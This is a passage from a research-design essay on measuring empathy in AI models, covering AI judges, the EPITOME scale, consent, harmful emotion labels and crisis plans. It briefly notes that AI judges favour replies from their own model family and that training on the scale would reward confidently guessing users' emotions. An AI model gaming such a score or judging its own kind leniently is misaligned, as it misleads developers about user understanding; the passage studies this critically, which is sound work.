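An AI judge is safest with narrow questions, such as "Did the reply name a feeling that the user had not named?" The developer should choose a judge from a different company than the assistant's, since models tend to rate replies from their own family higher. Before relying on the judge, the developer should compare its answers with those of human coders on a few hundred replies.

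### How a wrong label can earn a high score

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their scale with replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack. For interpretation, "I understand how you feel" gets 1 point and "This must be terrifying" gets 2 because it names the feeling, though nobody asks the person whether it is terrifying. For exploration, "What happened?" gets 1 point and "Are you feeling alone right now?" gets 2 because it names something specific. For the user in the car, "What are you feeling?" would probably get 1 point as an exploration, and "You're feeling envious" 2 points as an interpretation, even if they aren't envious.

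Suppose an assistant tells each of 100 users which emotion they feel and is right about 40 of them. Its average interpretation score is 2.0, because wrong labels score the same as right ones. If only the labels that matched users' private ratings counted, the average would be 0.8. An assistant that opened with a question instead would score 0, so training a model to raise this score would teach it to guess users' emotions rather than ask about them.

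EPITOME measures the empathy that a reply expresses, so this isn't quite a flaw in it. Sharma and colleagues note that the recipient may perceive that empathy differently, and that asking people in distress for ratings carries ethical risks. The problem arises when developers treat the score as evidence that an assistant understands its users.

Asking people how empathetic a reply seems doesn't solve this, because a vivid guess can be very appealing. In one scenario used by Lv and colleagues, a woman's husband comes home late and without a gift on their anniversary. The reply from the Chinese model Doubao included a question about whether, as she forced a smile, it was "like something was stuck in your chest". The researchers praised the reply for its precise emotional attunement, but the woman was fictional, so nobody could check whether she felt that way. Doubao ranked first for empathetic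 understanding in Chinese, although it was worse than GPT-5 at identifying hidden emotions in the same language. Participants in the PAIR study also felt understood almost regardless of how accurate the model's estimates were.

Developers should therefore score accuracy separately from empathy, using ratings that people gave before they saw any label. *EmoHarbor* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that AI judges agreed better with human ratings when they also received a description of what the user was thinking and feeling at each turn. Another model invented those descriptions, whereas a trial would have the users' own.

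### Consent, harmful labels and crises

An experiment that may alter people's feelings needs explicit consent, even though companies routinely test changes on users without asking each of them. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts nearly 700,000 users saw. The study drew wide criticism when it appeared in 2014, largely because users hadn't knowingly agreed to take part. Participants in a naming trial should know that the assistant may comment on their feelings, that its way of replying is chosen at random, and that they can stop at any time.

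Researchers should tell participants that the study is about suggestion, but they can wait until afterwards, since knowing earlier could change the result. Ibrahim and colleagues told their participants that the chatbot's approval had been part of the experiment and wasn't a real judgment of their behavior. In a study of naming, researchers should explain that the assistant's word for an emotion may have been wrong and may have felt right partly because the assistant suggested it.

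Researchers should not give users a harmful label to test whether they adopt it. In the symptom experiments, false information still affected people's ratings a week later, and a user who wrongly comes to believe they are traumatized may go on believing it for much longer. The design with first- and second-ranked words largely avoids this risk, because users have already said that they feel both emotions to some degree. Researchers should exclude anyone who gives their second-ranked emotion the lowest possible rating, and keep clinical and accusing words off the list.

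The trial also needs a plan for users who may be in danger. Models can't handle this alone. The nine that Lv and colleagues tested judged the severity of a crisis correctly in only 42% to 72% of English cases, though they tended to overestimate it. The assistant should be able to reach trained people whenever the trial is running. If a user mentions suicide, the assistant should drop the trial's assigned wording, ask directly about their safety, and give them contacts that work where they live. The assistant also needs an alternative for someone who refuses to call a helpline, because repeating the number won't help.

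Someone outside the research team should check the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial if one group is doing clearly worse. Users who had a crisis should stay in the analysis, since leaving them out could hide harm caused by one way of replying.
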